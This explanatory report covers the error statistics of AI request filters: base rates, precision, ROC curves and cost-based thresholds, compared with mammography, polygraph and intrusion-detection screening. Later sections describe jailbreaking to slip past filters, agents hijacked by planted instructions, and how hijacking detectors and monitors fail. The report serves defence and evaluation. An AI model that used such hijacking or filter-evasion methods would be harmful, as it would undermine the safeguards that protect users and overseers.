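# Why filters for harmful AI requests fail differently for narrow and diffuse harms

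## How a filter's errors are counted

Companies that offer AI models to the public use automated checks to screen requests. When a user seems to be asking for help with a weapon, a fraud or a break-in, they may get a refusal or a reply from a weaker model, or a human reviewer may later read the conversation. In this report, "filter" means any such check. Some filters are separate programs, usually small AI models called classifiers, that read the conversation as it happens. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the main model. All filters stop some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through, and adjusting a given filter to make fewer errors of one kind produces more of the other.

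Reading mammograms and detecting network intruders required yes-or-no decisions on ambiguous evidence long before AI companies faced the same problem. The mathematics for counting errors in those fields applies almost unchanged to AI filters, and it explains why a filter for nuclear weapons questions fails differently from a filter for political manipulation.

### What happens when a filter fires

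The system can refuse a flagged request or take the milder step of sending it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists offensive hacking and much of dual-use biology (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses) among the subjects that lead to fallback. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of sending them to another model. The checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

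A filter can also leave the reply alone and alert a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and conversations for possible violence. Trained staff read the flagged material in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Steering is an option between refusing and alerting. In Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, when a classifier detects possible spam or malware, the system adds instructions that change how the model responds.

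How much a mistake should count depends on which of these responses the filter triggers, because a user who gets a slightly weaker answer loses less than a user who gets no answer.

### Narrow and diffuse harms

A narrow harm category is rare in traffic and looks unlike ordinary use. Experts can define it precisely, and a single exchange (a request and its reply) can reveal it. A diffuse harm category has unclear boundaries, turns up more often, and shares its wording with ordinary use. It often becomes apparent only across many exchanges or from the user's purpose. "Narrow" and "diffuse" are working labels, not established terms, and each combines four properties that should be considered separately.

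A harm is sharply defined if competent people would label the same exchange the same way. Often they do not. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for spotting unethical conduct by AI models, people rated the same material on a scale from 0 to 5. Their agreement averaged 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A filter can hardly match such labels more closely than the labelers match one another, so part of its measured error comes from the definition.

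Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all requests, or of all users, that are truly harmful. It varies enormously between categories, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes the usual safety tests for ignoring this. If a model fails on 1% of harmful requests, it will fail far more often in a common category than in a rare one. The paper proposes multiplying the failure rate by the category's share of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to get a rough estimate of how often the failure happens in use. This estimate doesn't measure how bad each failure is.

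Overlap is the extent to which the filter cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The difficult cases are hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a security engineer's request to find the flaws in code she maintains.

The remaining property is whether a single exchange shows the harm. OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless by itself while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests danger. Anthropic makes the same point about automated influence operations, which may look like violations only in aggregate, so it summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries for account-level signs of trouble. Errors on such harms should be counted by user or campaign, because even a well-trained filter can miss them if it scores one exchange at a time.

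These properties often occur together, but not always. Very few users are planning a mass shooting, as in a narrow category, but such a plan may become apparent only over weeks of conversation. Specialists can say fairly exactly which laboratory steps would help someone make a biological weapon, but a vaccine researcher may need some of the same steps. It therefore helps to check which of the four properties a category has before relying on its label as narrow or diffuse.

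### Four outcomes and one formula

A filter either fires or stays silent, and the request is either harmful or harmless. That gives four outcomes.

| | Request is harmful | Request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Filter fires | True positive (a catch) | False positive (a false alarm) |
| Filter stays silent | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

Three ratios can be calculated from this table. Recall, R, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, or catches divided by catches plus misses. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags, or false alarms divided by everything in the right-hand column. Precision, P, is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, or catches divided by everything in the top row. People often confuse recall with precision, but a filter can catch 95% of harmful requests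 and still be wrong about nearly every request it flags.

When harms are rare, accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a nearly useless measure of a filter. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) explains that when most cases are harmless, the many correct negatives keep accuracy high even if the filter misses many harmful ones. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate.

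Precision follows from the other quantities in a few steps. Let p be the prevalence and take N requests. Then pN of them are harmful and the filter catches pRN. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and the filter wrongly flags (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the catches by all the flags removes N and leaves

P = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

*PreAct-Bench* uses this formula to restate its results at a chosen base rate. This is necessary because the proportion of harmful cases in a test set may be very different from that in real traffic, in which case precision on the test set does not indicate precision in use.

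The same relation is easier to work with as odds. Odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. In that form,

P / (1 − P) = p / (1 − p) × R / F

The odds that a flagged request is harmful equal the prior odds, meaning the odds before filtering, multiplied by R/F. This ratio is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely a harmful request is to be flagged than a harmless one. The filter affects the result only through R/F, and the traffic only through the prior odds.

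### Ten million exchanges

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges and runs one filter for a narrow harm and another for a diffuse one. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Narrow filter | Diffuse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 5% |
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 100,000 |
| Catches | 95 | 80,000 |
| Misses | 5 | 20,000 |
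| False alarms | about 5,000 | 495,000 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 14% |

The narrow filter is far better at distinguishing harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900, against 16 for the diffuse filter. Yet about 98 in 100 of its flags are wrong, because the prior odds that an exchange is harmful are only 1 to 99,999. The diffuse filter's flags are right seven times as often, but it interrupts one in 20 harmless exchanges, about a hundred times the narrow filter's rate of one in 2,000.

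Precision alone is a poor guide to how much trouble a filter causes. Almost any filter for a harm as rare as weapons development would have a share of false alarms close to the weapons filter's 98%. The burden on users comes from the false-positive rate, and it is uneven. The narrow filter's 5,000 false alarms will fall mostly on people whose work produces hard negatives. A filter that interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000 overall may interrupt a specialist in the neighboring field several times a day.

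Both filters are less accurate than a filter that never fires. The narrow filter gets 99.95% of its decisions right and the diffuse one about 94.9%, while never firing would get 99.999% and 99% right, respectively.

The table includes the filter's misses, but an operator cannot see them. Reviewing flagged exchanges is enough to measure precision, but measuring recall also requires checking the exchanges the filter let pass. In the diffuse case, about one unflagged exchange in 470 is a miss, so a sample of a few thousand would contain some. In the narrow case, it is about one in 2 million, and no one will read that many. The operator therefore has to estimate a narrow filter's recall from test requests that people wrote to resemble real ones, and the 95% figure is reliable only if the resemblance is close.

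### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most filters give each request a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter acts. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the resulting trade-off with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who treats every eye at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and treat some healthy ones. Lowering the cutoff catches more disease but also leads the doctor to treat more healthy eyes, and no cutoff eliminates both kinds of error.

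The distance between the two groups of scores has a standard measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and the formula assumes the same spread in both groups. d′ measures overlap, the third of the four properties above. A d′ of 0 means that the groups coincide and the filter does no better than chance. If the scores also follow bell curves, we can calculate d′ from the two error rates alone as z(R) − z(F), where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. The narrow filter in the example then has a d′ of about 4.9 and the diffuse filter about 2.5. These values are rough, especially the 4.9, because real scores may not follow a bell curve so far into the tails.

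Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The name comes from the theory of detecting electronic signals, which dates from the 1950s. The curve starts at the lower left, where a very strict threshold means that the filter almost never fires, and bends up to the upper right, where it fires at nearly everything. A larger d′ lifts the whole curve toward the upper left corner. Moving the threshold only slides the operator along it. For the diffuse filter, the slide looks like this:

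| False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 21% | 4,950 | 79,000 | 81% |
| 1% | 56% | 99,000 | 44,000 | 36% |
| 5% | 80% | 495,000 | 20,000 | 14% |
| 20% | 95% | 1,980,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

If an operator set the diffuse filter to interrupt harmless exchanges as rarely as the narrow one does, it would let four-fifths of the harm through. Setting it to catch as large a share of the harm as the narrow one does would mean interrupting a fifth of all harmless exchanges. Only a better filter, or better evidence for it to work on, would avoid this tradeoff.

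Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. Swets and colleagues describe this area as how often a diagnostician, shown one positive and one negative case at random, picks out the positive one. The diffuse filter's area would be about 0.96, which sounds excellent and is compatible with every row of the table above.

The area under the curve also averages over thresholds that no one would use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that deployed classifiers often need a false-positive rate below 1%. It tested whether models are better at detecting unsafe content and invented facts when they reason step by step first. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but lowered recall at the strict thresholds needed to keep false positives that low, so a developer who compared filters by overall accuracy would have chosen the worse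 one for deployment.

Prevalence appears nowhere in the ROC curve. Recall is a proportion of harmful requests alone, and the false-positive rate is a proportion of harmless requests alone. If harmful requests doubled in number and kept the same character, catches and misses would both double and recall would stay where it was. Precision combines the two columns, so it moves. Exchanging the prevalences in the example shows by how much:

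| Precision when harm is | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter (R/F = 1,900) | 2% | 95% |
| Diffuse filter (R/F = 16) | 0.016% | 14% |

The narrow filter has poor precision only because the harm it looks for is rare. If the same filter were used on a harm as common as the diffuse one, 19 of every 20 alarms would be correct. The diffuse filter would be correct about once in 6,000 alarms if it were used on the rare harm.

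Prevalence doesn't change the curve as long as the kind of harmless traffic stays the same. If a company tests a filter on everyday chat and then sells the model to drug developers, the harmless requests will include more hard negatives. This will shrink d′, so the curve measured on everyday chat will no longer apply.

### Where to put the threshold

The ROC curve shows which combinations of errors are on offer. Choosing among them requires a view of what the errors cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let q be the probability that a particular request is harmful, given its score. Acting on the request has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, since it does damage only if the request was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

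q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses it to derive the probability threshold for acting. A filter should act when the probability of harm is above 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and above 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. The threshold should vary from case to case when the costs of errors do.

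On the ROC curve the rule becomes a slope. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a request sitting exactly at the threshold. Swets and colleagues give the best slope as the odds against harm multiplied by a ratio of benefits and costs. If the benefit of a right decision is counted as part of the cost of getting it wrong, their formula reduces to

best slope = (1 − p) / p × C_FP / C_FN

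A steep slope means a strict threshold. The best slope is 2 when a third of cases are positive and all errors are equally bad. When positives and negatives are equally common, but being right about a positive matters twice as much as being right about a negative, the best slope is 1/2. Diagnosticians reportedly work at slopes between about 5 and 1/5.

Rare harms are far outside that range. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best slope is close to 100,000, and a filter set that strictly would almost never flag anything. Anyone who runs a filter for a harm this rare has therefore judged a miss to be far worse than a false alarm, even if they never wrote down a ratio. The formula lets us calculate that ratio from the threshold. If the example's scores follow bell curves, the narrow filter's setting makes sense when a miss is about 1,700 times as bad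 as a false alarm, and the diffuse filter's when it is about 36 times as bad.

These figures depend on the request at the threshold, which is always less suspicious than the average flagged request. About 2% of the requests the narrow filter flags are harmful, but a request that only just trips it has about a one in 1,700 chance of being harmful. Precision is an average over all flagged requests, and an operator deciding whether to loosen the filter needs to know how likely the requests near the threshold are to be harmful.

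Commercial filters only loosely follow the rule of weighing the probability that content is unsafe together with how bad each kind of error would be. Google's *Safety settings*, which documents the developer interface to its Gemini models, describes adjustable filters that block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. The developer sets a threshold for each category, and so has to judge by intuition how bad each kind of error would be. Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for its cloud customers, describes a separate severity score and a default method that blocks content when either score reaches the chosen level. This is closer to the rule, but because the method doesn't weigh the two scores together, it will block a trivial violation that is nearly certain and also a grave one that is almost certainly absent.

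Under this rule, a filter should block even requests that are probably harmless when a miss would do enough harm. Operators call this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as setting the classifiers to trigger on requests "that we know are likely benign", so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company set a much larger margin for hacking requests than in any earlier launch.

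The example shows the effect of a wide margin. Suppose a miss in the narrow category is a million times as bad as a false alarm. The best slope then falls to 0.1, and the threshold drops. Recall rises from 95% to about 99.8%, which adds roughly five catches, while false alarms rise from 5,000 to about 227,000. The filter therefore interrupts about 46,000 more users for each extra catch, which is well worth it if the assumed million-to-one ratio is right. Anthropic illustrates its margin with a diagram but puts no figure on either kind of error, so outsiders cannot check the trade-off.

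Anthropic's account gives a further reason for the margin, which the glaucoma model does not cover. People rewrite their requests to get past a filter, a practice known as jailbreaking, whereas eye pressure does not change to avoid detection. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks shift what gets through only slightly. If the margin is wide, a small shift lets through requests that were probably harmless anyway, rather than the dangerous ones it would let through if there were no margin. This argument is sensible, but the margin gives no protection against a jailbreak that opens up the whole category.

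A margin can also shrink without a rise in misses if the filter itself improves. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company did this by rewriting the rules that define harmful content and retraining the classifier on them.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the filter does when it fires. Fallback lowers C_FP because the user still gets an answer, so it justifies a lower threshold than refusal would. Human review doesn't interrupt the user, but it takes staff time. At an assumed pace of 200 conversations a day, one reviewer could clear the narrow filter's flags in about five weeks of work but would need more than ten years to clear the diffuse filter's 575,000. Swets and colleagues point out that a diagnostician with several possible actions can set several thresholds, reserving stronger actions for higher probabilities. An AI company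 could, for example, use fallback at a chance of one in a thousand, refuse at one in ten, and ban a user only after a person has read the conversation.

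## Screening for tumours, spies and network intruders

Breast screening, polygraph tests for government employees and computer network monitoring all look for something rare in a large population. Mammography has the best record of the three, largely because a doubtful result leads to a better test, which polygraph examiners don't have.

### Mammography

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. England's National Health Service (NHS) offers one every three years to women from about 50 to 70. If the images look suspicious, the clinic asks the woman back for further tests. Radiologists call this step "recall", but "callback" avoids confusion with the other meaning of recall, the share of harms caught.

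Breast screening in England found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). The year before, clinics referred 68,664 women for further checks and found 16,677 cancers, so about 24% of the women called back had cancer (NHS England, *Record breast screening level*, 2025). American clinics call back far more of the women they screen and find fewer cancers among them. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) cites a callback rate of 12%, with cancer in only 4.4% of the women called back.

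| Per 1,000 women screened | England, 2023/24 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Callbacks | 35 | 120 |
| Cancers found | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| False alarms | 27 | 115 |
| Precision | 24% | 4.4% |

The odds that a callback is correct (cancers found divided by false alarms) are about seven times better in England. Finding more cancers per 1,000 women accounts for a factor of 1.6, and raising fewer false alarms for a factor of 4.3. English screening finds more cancers partly because more of the women screened have cancer. They are older, and a tumor has three years to grow between visits, whereas most of the American examinations that Ho and colleagues studied were annual and many were of women in their forties. The lower rate of false alarms suggests that English radiologists use a stricter threshold. If so, they probably miss some cancers that American radiologists would catch, but callback figures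 alone cannot show how many.

Women are screened many times, so a woman's chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than the rate per visit. Ho and colleagues followed 903,495 women through almost 3 million examinations. They estimated that, with ordinary digital mammography, 56.3% of women screened every year would have at least one false callback within ten years, compared with 38.1% of women screened every two years. The estimates were lower with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, at 49.6% and 35.7%. About 8.2% of annual digital examinations led to a false callback. If examinations were independent, ten at that rate would produce at least one false callback 57.5% of the time, which is close to the 56.3% estimate.

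The ten-year figure varies widely between women. Among women in their forties screened every year with tomosynthesis, it was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones. Dense tissue makes it harder to tell that a breast is healthy, much as technical vocabulary makes it harder to tell that a specialist's request is harmless.

AI filters accumulate false alarms in the same way, but faster. The narrow filter in the earlier example interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000. If false alarms were spread evenly across users, someone with ten harmless exchanges a day would have an 84% chance of at least one interruption within a year.

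### AI-supported reading in the MASAI trial

In most European programs two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), that tested whether software could direct that effort better. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images unaided. They were instructed to call back women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

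*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines both reports.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Callbacks | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
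| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with seven more false alarms. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%, and the results showed this. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the drop could be due to chance.

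Cancer screening programmes can measure recall because many of the tumours that radiologists overlook later cause symptoms and are diagnosed as interval cancers. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and about 82 interval cancers appeared later, which gives a recall of 338/420, or 80.5%. An operator of an AI filter has no such record of misses and has to estimate recall from test requests.

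Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of tumors, so most of the extra ones found would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the mildest kind of pre-invasive growth. Still, screening always finds some tumors that would never have hurt anyone, and counting them raises recall. A filter's recall can rise in the same way when its operator counts trivial violations as harmful.

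The software never decided alone whether to call a woman back. It gave the top score of 10 to 3,800 women, more than three times as many as were called back. The radiologists called back only 39% of the women in the extra-high group. Acting on the score alone would have produced far more false alarms. The results come from one region with an unusually low callback rate, one AI program and one make of mammography machine, and the radiologists knew which group's mammograms they were reading.

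### Why a second test makes a weak first test tolerable

Three-quarters of English callbacks and more than nine-tenths of American ones are false alarms, yet few doctors regard screening as broken. A callback leads to more images, and a doctor recommends a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, only if these still look suspicious. In the data of Ho and colleagues, digital mammography produced 227,485 false callbacks but only 30,058 false recommendations for biopsy, so further imaging spared most of these women a biopsy. Surgeons do not remove a breast because of a mammogram alone, and each step costs more than the one before and applies to fewer people.

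Bayes' theorem shows how much a second test can add. Let A and B be the events that two tests fire. For a case that sets off both,

odds of harm = p / (1 − p) × Pr(A and B | harmful) / Pr(A and B | harmless)

where Pr(… | harmful) means the probability among harmful cases. The probability that both tests fire is the probability that A fires, times the probability that B fires when A has already done so. Among harmful cases this is R_A × Pr(B | A, harmful), and among harmless cases it is F_A × Pr(B | A, harmless). Substituting both gives

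odds of harm = p / (1 − p) × R_A / F_A × Pr(B | A, harmful) / Pr(B | A, harmless)

The last ratio is the likelihood ratio of test B among cases that A has already flagged. It equals B's ordinary ratio, R_B/F_B, when the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that A's result gives no information about B's result within either the harmful group or the harmless group. Without conditional independence, the two likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the departures from it in the two groups happen to cancel. The condition concerns only the tests' errors, so two good tests can meet it and still agree often, because both respond to the same tumor.

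Out of 10 million exchanges, the narrow filter from the earlier example produces 95 catches and about 5,000 false alarms. Suppose a second filter, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, checks everything the first one flags. If the two filters' errors are independent, the second keeps about 86 of the catches and only 50 of the false alarms, which raises precision from 2% to 63%. But if the same hard negatives mislead both filters, the second could have the same test scores and still wrongly flag half of the first one's false alarms. That would leave 2,500 false alarms and a precision of about 3%.

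Requiring both filters to fire also lowers recall, from 95% to 85.5%. If an operator instead acted when either filter fired, and their errors were independent, recall would rise to 99.5%, but false alarms would grow to about 105,000.

Biopsy comes close to meeting the condition because it uses different evidence from an X-ray. A harmless lump that looks like a tumor on an X-ray can look nothing like one under a microscope. When AI companies send requests through a filter that takes little compute and then a more capable one, both usually read the same text, so they are likely to share some errors. The MASAI researchers could also settle each case from a pathologist's report on the tissue, whereas nobody can examine what a user intended to do with an answer.

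### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. American security agencies use it to look for spies among their own staff. The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, paid for a review of the evidence, published as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its best-known example compares the results of two thresholds in a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies.

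| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio, R/F | 5 | 51 |

Both columns describe the same test. The Council assumed an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 (a d′ of about 1.8), deliberately higher than the research supports. At the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies keep their access to secrets.

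The Council called this choice unacceptable and judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". That conclusion does not follow from the numbers alone. By the rule given earlier, the lenient threshold makes sense if missing a spy is about 870 times as bad as wrongly failing a loyal employee, and for nuclear secrets some people would accept that ratio. The 1,606 failures are so hard to accept because polygraph screening, unlike medical screening, has no accurate follow-up test, a contrast the Council itself draws. It recommends that agencies which insist on polygraph screening treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

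Real screening is probably less accurate than the example. The Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes staged in a laboratory. Someone who has just taken part in a mock theft knows what a lie about it would be. A screening examiner has to ask something much vaguer, such as whether the employee has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorized person, and both of them may be unsure what counts. The agencies had no clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. Polygraph screening therefore looks for something as rare as a narrow harm but as poorly defined as a diffuse one.

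A poor detector may still deter offenders. The Council thought that polygraph programs probably discourage some spying and prompt some confessions, provided that employees believe in the test. It also warned that officials who share this belief may relax other precautions. Deterrence also makes a filter's results harder to interpret. If would-be offenders stay away because they know about a filter, prevalence falls and so does precision, so successful deterrence makes the filter look worse.

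Testing fewer people can also improve precision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the number of employees covered by the department's program fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. If all ten spies in the Council's example worked in a sensitive group of 1,000, testing only that group at the lenient threshold would still catch eight of them, with about 158 false alarms instead of 1,598. Precision would rise to almost 5% with no loss of recall. The gain depends on knowing where the spies are likely to be, and a spy outside the group would not be tested.

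### The false-positive rate that a rare harm requires

Low prior odds make the polygraph fail and hamper the prediction of suicide, and they are even lower in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how low an intrusion detector's false alarm rate must be for the detector to be useful. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

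Rearranging the precision formula gives the false-positive rate that a detector needs in order to reach a chosen precision:

F = p / (1 − p) × R × (1 − P) / P

For a precision of one half, the last fraction is 1 and F is almost exactly p × R. A detector therefore raises more false alarms than true ones as soon as its false-positive rate exceeds the prevalence times the recall. At Axelsson's site, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%, which means one false alarm and two real ones a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be excellent in most fields, it raises 100 false alarms a day and its precision drops to 2%.

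Improving recall does little to raise precision. When Axelsson lowered recall from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm rate, precision fell only from 66% to 58%. He did not expect the problem to ease with time, because faster computers write more log records and the number of intrusions is unlikely to grow as fast.

Axelsson demands high precision because he assumes that the site's only security officer, who has other duties, will stop paying attention if most alarms are false. He had no experiments on computer security to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also recalls an old burglars' rule to attack an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

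This argument applies to AI filters that alert a human reviewer. It applies much less to filters that automatically send flagged requests to a weaker model, because no reviewer is there to lose patience with false alarms. The narrow filter in the earlier example has a false-positive rate about 50 times too high for a precision of one half. That would be a serious defect if every flag alerted a security officer, but it may be acceptable if flagged requests only fall back to a weaker model.

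Axelsson also distinguishes two ways of detecting intruders, which roughly match the difference between narrow and diffuse harms. In signature detection, staff describe forbidden behavior in advance and the system looks for matches. This catches known attacks quickly but misses new ones. In anomaly detection, the system learns what is normal for each user and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks and insiders who abuse legitimate access, but a patient intruder can change his behavior gradually until the system classifies it as normal.

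### Easy cases, hard cases and hijacked agents

Axelsson's calculation, like the polygraph table, uses a single false-positive rate for all harmless cases. In 1978 two physicians, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, explained why such a figure can mislead. Researchers often try a new test on people who are plainly ill and people who are plainly healthy, and it separates them easily. When doctors then use the test on patients with early disease, or with another illness that causes similar signs, it produces more false negatives and false positives. This is now called the spectrum effect, because the results depend on the range of cases in the study.

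The effect on false alarms is a weighted average. If a share h of harmless cases are hard negatives,

F = (1 − h) × F_easy + h × F_hard

and an operator who knows only F cannot predict what will happen when h changes. Recall behaves in the same way as the mix of blatant and subtle harms shifts.

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email or payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it will read. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool use. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test cases. Real attacks are likely to be much rarer, so the researchers recalculated precision for traffic in which 2% of sessions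 are attacks.

One of their detectors combined the identity of the tools with simple features of the agent's behavior, such as how many steps it took. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.879. With the threshold set to catch about 80% of the attacks in its training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught.

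| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Every row uses the same detector, threshold and attack rate, so the threefold change in precision comes only from the harmless sessions. A company that reports a filter's precision therefore tells outsiders little unless it also describes the harmless traffic. The 2% attack rate is an assumption that nobody has checked against deployed agents, and the sessions were synthetic.

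Some detectors in the study did much better, but their scores were misleading. One that read the full text of each session reached an AUROC of 0.999 with no false alarms because it had learned the stock phrases that the benchmark's creators used to generate each type of session. On a second collection, of recorded agent runs, its AUROC was 0.520, barely better than guessing. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request, held up best across both collections. It scored 0.930 on the recorded runs without training on either collection. But when it ran on an open model and used its own decision rule, its precision at a 2% attack rate was only 0.096.

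### Human reviewers miss rare targets

Low prevalence reduces precision even if the detector's performance stays the same. Human searchers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did.

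Other laboratories have repeated this result many times, and it also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough to leave the prevalence of cancer almost unchanged. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the hospital's experts had missed in their daily work. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

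Researchers disagree about the cause. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff proposed that many of the misses are slips of the hand by people who have fallen into a rhythm of answering "nothing there". That could explain part of the result in a fast laboratory task, but less so for radiologists who take their time over each image. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 members of the public who looked for targets present in either a tenth or half of the trials.

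People may also miss rare targets because they set a stricter threshold for reporting one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 1 when half the images contain a target, and 99 when one in 100 does. A searcher trying to minimize errors should therefore become much stricter as targets become rarer, and will miss more of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyze the effect as this kind of shift. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they were right. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect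 if people had loosened their threshold without getting better at telling targets from other things.

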